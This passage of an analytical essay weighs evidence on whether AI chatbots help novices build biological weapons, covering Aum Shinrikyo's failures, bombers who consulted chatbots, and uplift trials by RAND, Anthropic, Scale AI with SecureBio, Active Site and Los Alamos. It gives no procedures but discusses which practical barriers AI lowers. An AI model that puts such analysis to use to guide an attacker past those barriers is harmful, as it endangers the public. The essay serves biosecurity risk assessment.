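The chemists' success was also unusual. The National Academies note that few such groups have had chemists with advanced degrees, and that producing a nerve agent on Aum's scale would ordinarily require state backing. Chemistry may be more accessible than biology for a terrorist group, as the CNAS study concluded, but that does not make it accessible to novices.

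### Two readings of Aum's failure

On one reading, Aum shows that formal training isn't enough. The cult had members with relevant degrees, money and several years to work, but it failed to hurt anyone with biological weapons. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the first obstacle hadn't stopped the cult, several others probably would have. Olvera likewise argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that bioweapons have historically come from teams with decades of experience and institutional support. On this reading, someone who gets the equivalent of the cult members' training from a chatbot should fail too.

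The other reading is that Aum failed at problems a good adviser might have solved. Bleek also thinks the cult's struggles came as much from its "often bungling approach" as from the inherent difficulty of the task, and that future groups may be less inept. Someone with the right background could have told Endo that he lacked the necessary expertise and where he was going wrong. Aum had no such person, but a similar group might now get that advice from a chatbot.

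Olvera imagines a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, which gives the whole project about a 0.8% chance of success. If an adviser raises three of the steps to 90% but can't help with the other four, the overall chance rises to 4.6%. That is nearly a sixfold increase, but the project still fails more than 95% of the time. If the adviser can raise all seven steps to 90%, the chance is about 48%. So if Aum faced several separate obstacles, as Bleek believes, an adviser would have had to help with nearly all of them to make success likely. Olvera thinks AI helps mainly with research and planning and leaves most of the physical work as hard as before.

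The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the group tries only once. Neither assumption fits Aum very well. A team with poor judgement is likely to get several steps wrong for the same reason, so correcting one bad habit could help with all of them. Aum also kept trying after its failures, and a group that learns from each attempt improves its chances. Both points make the second reading somewhat more plausible than the simple multiplication suggests.

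Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much know-how belongs to teams and to the way an organisation runs its work, which also supports the first reading. A group can't get that know-how just by recruiting someone with the right degree. If the trained staff of the Soviet facility at Stepnogorsk struggled for years, a new group that couldn't openly ask for help would probably struggle even more.

Aum had many of the organisational problems she describes. According to the study's summary, which Wittes reproduces, the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but left them with few skills to draw on. The hierarchy gave power and resources to people who weren't well placed to judge the programmes. CNAS reports that leaders also exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear and chemical weapons development efforts* attributes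 the cult's difficulties to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

The same organisation made sarin, so bad management alone can't explain why its biological programme failed, or the chemical programme would have failed too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument could still hold if biology depends more than chemistry on shared, unwritten knowledge, which is close to what Danzig says. But then the explanation relies on the nature of the field as well as on the organisation.

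AI would affect some of these organisational problems more than others. It could weaken the trade-off between secrecy and skill, since a small group could consult a chatbot on an unfamiliar subject instead of recruiting another specialist who might talk. Exaggerated reports and a leader's whims are harder to fix with better advice. In 1990 Aum went ahead with its attacks, ignoring its own tests, which had shown no sign that its product could harm anything.

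The first reading therefore seems to explain Aum better, because advice would have helped only if the leaders had been willing to act on it. The second is a reasonable warning about other groups, particularly small ones with nobody to impress. Someone working alone has no hierarchy to distort the work, although he also has no colleagues to supply what he lacks.

### What a handful of cases can show

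Aum's biological programme and the 2001 letters are the only two known non-state attempts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, according to Bleek. Only the letters killed anyone. Even if these were a random sample of such attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, because we know so much about Aum's failures in biology largely as a result of its success with sarin, which led to a police investigation and put its leaders in prison, where researchers could later interview them.

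Other attempts may have gone undetected, since even the known ones were easy to miss. Public health officials in Oregon considered whether the outbreak was deliberate and thought it unlikely. They learned the source only when the FBI investigated the commune for other crimes, as CHDS recounts. The authorities did not notice Aum's 1990 attacks. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

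These gaps bias the record in different directions. If would-be attackers often fail without being noticed, the known cases make success look more common than it is. If health officials sometimes mistake an attack for a natural outbreak, the record is missing successes too. Either way, more people have tried than we know about.

We also can't tell from the historical record alone whether attacks are rare because few people want to carry one out or because many want to but can't. AI that raises the chance of success could lead to many more attacks if ability is the main obstacle, but even a large increase in that chance would add few if the main obstacle is lack of intent.

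The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins suggested in 1975 that motive limited terrorist attacks. His maxim, quoted in The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, was that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The Oregon group partly fits, since it wanted to make people ill rather than kill them, but it didn't want anyone watching. Aum doesn't fit at all. The article argues that modern terrorists have shown they are willing to kill on a large scale. That disproves the maxim as a universal rule, but it doesn't show how many such people there are or whether they would choose biological weapons over bombs.

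Fear of the police may also have limited what these groups achieved. Japanese police were lax in pursuing Aum, but even occasional action led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. A group that worked faster with AI would be less exposed to such interruptions.

Forecasts based on Aum haven't been accurate. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a terrorist attack causing mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years. No such attack happened in that time. This is a reason to be sceptical of alarming predictions about AI, though the forecasters were judging groups that had no access to it. Danzig's team drew the less comforting lesson from Aum's persistence that a group's early failures may be a warning that it will eventually succeed. Asahara concluded from his biologists'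 failures that the United States had exaggerated the threat to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

### Recent attackers who used chatbots

American officials have confirmed at least two cases in which a suspect consulted a chatbot before an attack, both involving explosives. In one, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado Springs, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 and was the only person to die. The Las Vegas sheriff said there was "clear evidence" that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Reynolds, 2025, *ChatGPT used by Colorado Springs man to plan Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion*).

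In May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the main suspect, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. Federal authorities said records from an AI chat application, which they didn't name, showed him researching explosives, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). They also arrested a second man, Daniel Park, on suspicion of helping to supply the chemicals. If Park did help, it is harder to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

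These cases show that some people planning violence use chatbots, and that at least one of them had a military background, but they don't show uplift. OpenAI told Reynolds's station that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but an expert the station interviewed also thought the information was available elsewhere online. Even if it was, ChatGPT might have saved him time or helped him understand what he found. A criminal investigation can't show whether it did, because there is no comparison group.

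## Does AI make novices capable?

Since 2024, researchers have run studies that include a comparison group, which a criminal investigation lacks. So far, AI has made novices much better at answering hard biology questions. It has helped them far less in the laboratory, where the largest trial found no significant increase in the share who finished its main sequence of tasks.

### Early studies of attack planning

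RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in 2024 in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model. The plans made with AI were not significantly better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the p-value as 0.64, so if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, RAND could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The teams also included people with relevant expertise, and the public models they used refused some of their requests, so the study doesn't clearly show how much AI can help novices.

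In a 2025 trial, Anthropic asked people with only basic backgrounds in the subject to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group with only the internet, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

These ratios compare marks for written plans, so they don't mean that a real attack would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic said that even the best plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The trials also had few participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* criticises earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10.

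The two studies used different participants, tasks and marking schemes, so their results don't establish that AI went from useless to planners in 2024 to useful by 2025. Models did improve a great deal in between, but the Amazon team's much larger planning study, published in 2026, found material uplift only for radiological weapons, which doesn't fit a simple upward trend.

### A study of biology questions

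In February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published the most detailed in silico study of novices. The study used eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

Ten of the 57 participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. The other 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Participants working with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro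 and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answer against another's.

In a study by Scale AI and SecureBio researchers, novices with AI answered a little over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Those with AI were therefore right roughly three and a half times as often. The researchers report that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and they rise faster than the chance itself. If we hold the internet-only accuracy at exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy between about 12% and 27% with AI. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong.

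The gain appeared on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology problems, for instance, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. To get a question right, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so they could not have scored that well by guessing.

The exception was a long virology exercise, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the exercise, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to search for the right source. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tests may have come from helping novices find information rather than understand it. But only 15 people did the exercise, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so we shouldn't rely heavily on this result.

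Four of the tests also had scores from experts who worked without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, including the virology test (28% to 22%) and a test about handling human pathogens (41% to 31%). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test (33% to 25%).

This comparison favors the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the same tests. The novice scores on the written tests also come from only ten people, some of whom may have been unusually good with AI, since the study included people with experience of evaluating language models. Those ten answered many questions between them, so the study is better evidence of which questions AI helps with than of how much a typical novice would gain.

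Models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, about twice what novices with AI scored. On LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as reading data and correcting faulty procedures, models alone scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. A novice could have improved on both tests by copying the questions into a good model and submitting its answers. But on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

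Novices could therefore gain more from AI simply by learning to use it better, even if the models don't improve. A high score on these tests also doesn't necessarily show that a novice is capable, because if the best strategy is to pass on the model's answer unread, the test mostly measures the model's ability.

The tests also leave out several things that an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to notice the problem or describe it in the right technical vocabulary, and in most cases they were given a list of possible answers. They also didn't have to carry out the answer by hand. Scale AI and SecureBio acknowledge that the study covered only digital tasks and call its relevance to physical laboratories "an urgent open question". They nevertheless suggest that AI may be lowering the barriers of both tacit knowledge and expertise. The claim about tacit knowledge goes beyond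 their evidence, because none of the tasks tested participants' physical skill.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial, which ran from June to August 2025, tested physical skill directly. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

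Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no guidance. The researchers told them what to achieve and left them to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for help, even by email.

Three of the five tasks made up the "core sequence", which stood in for the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The trial's main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. The researchers registered this outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't pick a more striking one afterwards, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These precautions are reassuring because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members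 include the companies that made the models.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
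| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The strongest result was for growing cells, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

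Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance at growing cells. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate, because they tested for an effect on four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. They argue that this would be too strict because each task reflects a separate skill.

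Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks. They used a statistical model that treated AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical, and that allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range, and an 86% chance that AI helps at all. If 12% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, a 1.42-fold gain would raise that to 17%, and the top of the interval would raise it to 31%. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

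The model estimated that AI raised a novice's chance of completing the full sequence 1.32-fold, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 1.42-fold gain across the three core tasks would instead give a nearly threefold increase. The gains don't multiply this way because the same few people tended to succeed at everything. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and 9 produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells successfully. Five people did both, whereas we would expect one or two if the achievements were unrelated.

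Those five people matter for the argument about novices because they completed the core sequence without AI. They were only about 1 in 15 of the internet group, but the total number of novices is enormous. We can't apply that rate outside the trial, because the trial supplied the laboratory and kept the tasks separate. The result does suggest that some novices are much closer to being capable than others. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, whichever group they were in.

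AI had a more consistent effect on how far people got. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it counts the steps differently.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. A separate task-by-task analysis of how far each person got estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%.

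Partial progress matters if an attacker can keep trying. Although the trial ended too early to test this, a person who has reached the fifth step after eight weeks may finish by week twelve, while someone who never got started probably won't.

### What the trial could have detected

In a companion survey, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) predicted on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. The researchers had planned for higher rates, 40% and 19%.

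The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work was. They also expected AI to raise a novice's chances from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial rules out a gain that large, since its 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But the forecast is also a 2.25-fold increase, and the trial's interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances, as long as those chances were low to begin with.

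This happened because the trial was designed for much higher success rates. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect, or 73% if AI had tripled the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than four times as many as Active Site recruited for its trial, which was already the largest of its kind.

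So "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference". The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, and it makes a modest benefit more likely than none. It doesn't establish whether that benefit is too small to matter or large enough to worry about. For a threat that involves a huge number of novices, the size of the benefit could considerably affect the total risk.

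The conditions of the trial were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or connect the stages into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, particularly assembling the DNA. But participants had only 156 hours, couldn't study between sessions, and had to work alone. Both groups faced the same conditions, so the comparison between them is still fair, but we can infer little from the success rates about how many novices could build a dangerous virus. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because a determined user might connect AI to specialised software or automated equipment.

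### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study by Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience spent about three days on a common procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

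Even if AI made no difference, a result at least as favourable to AI as this threefold gain would occur about one time in four. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better question for the model, so the AI group wasn't relying on AI alone. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four of five. The paper gives the internet group's total as three of five, but it also says that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second try, which would make two. The gap between the groups therefore either narrowed from two people to one or stayed at two, depending on which total is right.

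The researchers' observations are more useful. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video, because they expected beginners to prefer being shown what to do. Participants found it distracting and went back to text. This version also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

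The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. The team prefers detailed observations of how AI helps or fails. Active Site's trial partly supports this view, since 153 participants weren't enough to settle its main question. But only a large trial can set an upper limit on the effect, which a study of ten people can't do. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that a wet-lab trial by Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but with only eight participants, it adds little to either side.

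### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the question study's 4.16 is an odds ratio and the laboratory's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the question study's figure is about 3.5, and its interval starts at around 2.4, just below the top of the laboratory interval. The laboratory ratios also had less room to rise. With the internet alone, 55% of people could grow cells, so help could raise that success rate by a factor of at most 1.8.

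Even so, the difference between the two studies' results is probably real. It can't be due to the models, because both studies used roughly the same ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, but it doesn't fit the results for individual tasks very well. Text is a poor way to teach someone how to handle a delicate sample or recognise healthy cells, and participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Yet AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, which specialists had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. AI showed no benefit in assembling DNA, which involves a lot of planning that people can do on a computer. If tacit knowledge were the full explanation, we would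 expect the opposite pattern, though the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about which pieces of DNA to use.

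Another reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that experts write the questions in most tests, and a well-written question specifies exactly what information is relevant. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know that anything is wrong, let alone how to describe it. If this matters, AI should also help less with open-ended work on paper than with set questions. The planning studies are weakly consistent with that. RAND found no significant benefit and the Amazon team found little cause for concern in biology, although Anthropic's trial points the other way.

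Finally, a test gives partial credit, but a laboratory project usually produces nothing if only half the steps are done correctly. In Olvera's seven-step example, the project still usually failed after an adviser had improved three of the steps. Similarly, the AI group in Active Site's study was ahead at nearly every step but not at the end of the core sequence.

### Newer models

Both main studies tested models that are now more than a year old. Active Site's participants did not get GPT-5 until 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using models released in 2026.

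A new trial might show a better result for AI, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice about the same work. According to an analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, current models can also accurately guide a user through the recovery of a dangerous human virus. But the question studies already measure accurate guidance, and it didn't reliably lead to better results in the laboratory in 2025. How much newer models would help depends on why the older ones didn't help more. If the main problem was bad advice, novices with a 2026 model might do much better than Active Site's participants. Better answers would make less difference if beginners mainly struggled to describe what they saw or control their hand movements.

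## Can novices tell when AI advice is wrong?

Novices often can't tell when AI advice is wrong, which limits how much they gain from it. A novice may spend weeks acting on a wrong answer that an expert could dismiss in a few minutes. Records from the Active Site trial suggest that in one task, wrong choices made at a computer stopped more participants than poor technique did. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so this limit is probably weakening, but it isn't clear how quickly.

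### How a wrong answer spoils a project

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that unskilled users can't judge AI's advice, which she also made to Hindustan Times, is a little too strong. People often follow advice they can't evaluate and learn from the result whether it was good. Someone who can't read code can run a program and see whether it works. This is much harder in a laboratory, where results come later and are more difficult to interpret.

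Joe Torres says the models in Active Site's trial would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants had some warning, since their four hours of AI training covered ways to reduce made-up answers, but people can't tell from a general warning which answer to doubt. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not notice when an answer is incomplete, or know what to ask next.

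An answer can also be wrong because a novice didn't know which details to mention. The model may then give advice that would be correct in a different situation. This error is particularly hard to catch because a novice who checks the advice may find reliable sources that agree with it.

A novice may not notice the mistake until much later. Olvera points out that checking the work at every stage takes time and can spoil the material, but that someone who skips a check may discover the failure three steps later. Even then, they can't tell from the failure alone what caused it. In one of Active Site's tasks, participants could send in samples every day and get test results within 24 hours. They could tell from a bad result that something had gone wrong, but a beginner could easily have blamed their technique when the plan was at fault, or the reverse.

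Small error rates add up over a project. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and a project depends on ten of them. If the errors are independent and the user catches none, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the user catches and corrects half of the errors, the chance that each answer ends up right rises to 95%, and the chance that all ten do rises to about 60%. The table shows the same calculation for other invented numbers.

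| Share of the model's answers that are right | User catches no errors | User catches half | User catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, as it was with Olvera's seven steps. One misunderstanding can produce several wrong answers in the same project, so at a given overall error rate, more of the other projects will be free of errors. We also don't know how many answers matter. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the trial, and most were presumably not critical.

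The calculation also allows only one attempt. With a 35% chance each time, a person who tried three times would have about a 72% chance of getting a full set of correct answers at least once, assuming they got fresh advice for each attempt. But someone who doesn't know which answer was wrong may repeat the same mistake, so trying again would help them much less.

### Where Active Site's participants went wrong

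A trial's success rate can't show whether bad advice was the problem. METR notes that the rate reflects both the model's capability and the participants' ability to use the model. To separate the two, someone has to read the conversations, and METR lists searching hundreds of pages for wrong advice as a challenge for future trials.

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND did this for one of the laboratory tasks, in which participants had to make a choice on a computer before starting the physical work. This choice was well suited to detecting bad advice because it required no manual skill and the researchers could check whether it was right.

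Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. The other 44 therefore seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it, which would make lack of practical skill the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had done on their last attempt. Only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had a workable plan.

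Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't succeed, 17 had a workable plan and 31 ended with one that could not have worked. Those 31 could try as often as they liked, but they either never found their mistake or ran out of time to correct it.

The 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with the wrong plan might have failed in the laboratory even with the right one. That seems likely for many of them, because the participants who chose the right plan may also have been more careful workers. Counting only the last attempt could also exaggerate the role of bad plans, since someone might have started with a workable plan, made a mistake carrying it out, and then changed the plan because they misunderstood what had gone wrong.

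Participants can also end up with a bad plan because they misread or ignore good advice. But the models made frequent errors in the conversations, and Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably conclude that these may partly explain the trial's low uplift. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI made their first request for materials sooner but asked for the right ones at a similar rate, so AI seems to have sped up their decisions without improving them.

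Between the second and eighth weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI users seem to have learned that the models were less useful than they had expected, but that doesn't mean they could identify which answers were wrong.

### Does training in a related field help?

A small experiment by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of SecureBio, suggests that a scientific education may be weak protection against bad AI advice when the question is unfamiliar. Such an education should offer some protection if novices can't recognise bad advice because they lack background knowledge.

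Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of a newly recognised biological danger, shortly before a technical report describing them was published. None of the participants knew about the report. He randomly assigned ten to use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web and two to use only the web, and gave everyone an hour. The ten with AI averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36 under the same marking scheme.

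The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one group had only two people, so we can't conclude that AI made anyone perform worse. The conversations are more informative. The model often made a plausible but mistaken claim early on, and the participants largely accepted it, so they overlooked several of the factors that made the danger serious.

Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to give it any hints. He asked it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were correct, and its summary of the conversation scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored only about 5 when he questioned it the same way. Sonnet could therefore produce a much better answer than the trained biologists had got from it.

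Esvelt already knew the answer, which gave him a larger advantage over the biologists than any skill at asking questions. He acknowledges that this probably helped him avoid irrelevant tangents, and that he may have given something away despite trying not to. An AI system also did the marking, and it could have favoured a summary written by AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku's summary was also written by AI and did very badly.

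The question was also unusually hard. All 43 people who wrote the technical report and a related article at first doubted that the danger was plausible, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. A biologist who accepted the model's mistake was making an error that leading specialists had also made. The same biologist might do much better on a routine laboratory problem whose answer is in a textbook.

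Even so, the experiment shows why a degree doesn't reliably show who can use AI safely or effectively. These participants had far more training than Active Site's, but they had little basis for rejecting a confident answer to this question. Seiichi Endo, Aum Shinrikyo's virologist, was in a similar position when he had to work with bacteria. People with scientific training may also be more willing to trust their own judgement in a neighbouring field, although Esvelt's experiment didn't test this.

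Training may protect people even less when AI analyses their data. Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, says in ScienceAlert's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* that investigators will struggle to notice if AI distorts a signal during a complex analysis, unless they understand in depth how the AI worked. He is less worried about AI that suggests ideas for researchers to test, because a bad suggestion should fail in the experiment.

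### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

Some sceptics, including Olvera, think most novices would fail even with good advice because they lack hands-on skill. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, likewise says that AI amplifies existing expertise without removing the need for it, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek news report on the British security service's warning about AI and biological weapons. She was talking about states and organisations that already employ experienced scientists, and she considers them the more serious concern today.

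In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) reply that this treats very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

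They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, including some still at school, enter an international biology competition every year. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone learning alone and in secret. The time estimates are based on the SecureBio team's own laboratory experience, which they put at about 60 years in total, rather than on a study.

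Active Site's trial provides some independent support. Few participants could measure small volumes of liquid accurately at first, so the organisers introduced an easier standard on the second day to let people move on. About 80% eventually passed the test without a teacher. Even without AI, participants were much better at growing cells than Hong and colleagues had expected. The researchers say this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult.

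Olvera's point about steps that must all succeed still applies after the reanalysis. If a novice had a 41% chance at each of three hands-on steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all three would be only about 7%. The real figure could be higher, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks and an attacker might have longer than eight weeks. It could also be lower, because the 41% is itself an upper estimate and Active Site supplied the laboratory.

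The more important disagreement is about whether a simple project can do without expert judgement. Olvera says every machine has its own faults, which people in an ordinary laboratory learn from experience and from colleagues. Someone working in secret has no such colleagues and can't safely call a technician. If she is right, even a well-documented procedure will fail in ways the instructions don't mention. Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that adjusting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, so their argument depends on many procedures tolerating a fair amount of error.

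Jia and colleagues are probably right about manual skill, at least for basic techniques. The ability to tell that something is wrong and work out why is more likely to remain a barrier than other parts of tacit knowledge. A model could conceivably provide some of that judgement, but it can't do the manual work for a novice. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on these barriers to a later article. Their paper is also not entirely independent of the reanalysis, since Nelly Mak is an author of both.

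### Do better models solve the problem?

More accurate models should help novices more than they help people who already catch most mistakes, because there are fewer errors left to catch. In the table above, when 90% of answers are right, a user who catches 90% of the errors is about 2.6 times as likely to get ten correct answers as one who catches none. When 99% are right, that user is only about 1.1 times as likely.

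Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made in the trial, and concluded that future trials could find greater uplift. Torres has also said that newer models appear less likely to invent the kind of plausible but wrong answers that misled his participants. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains on biology tests were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

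A more accurate model won't always reduce the number of errors in a project, because a novice may use it to attempt a longer one. If a project depended on a hundred answers, a model with 99% accuracy would have only a 37% chance of getting them all right. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to notice, and people who rarely see a model make a mistake may stop checking. But for a project of fixed length, greater accuracy clearly makes the novice's poor judgement less important.

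Models have also become better at handling badly written questions, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. A model can also ask for missing details, so the user does not have to guess what is relevant. However, the user must still observe those details correctly and may not know how to answer.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) offers a comparison from outside biology. People tried to help a robot recover from a failure by following requests written by recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Those with reference information about the task succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those without it. So the models' instructions did not reliably include everything a less informed person needed. However, the requests were fixed in advance, and a chatbot that could answer questions might have narrowed the gap.

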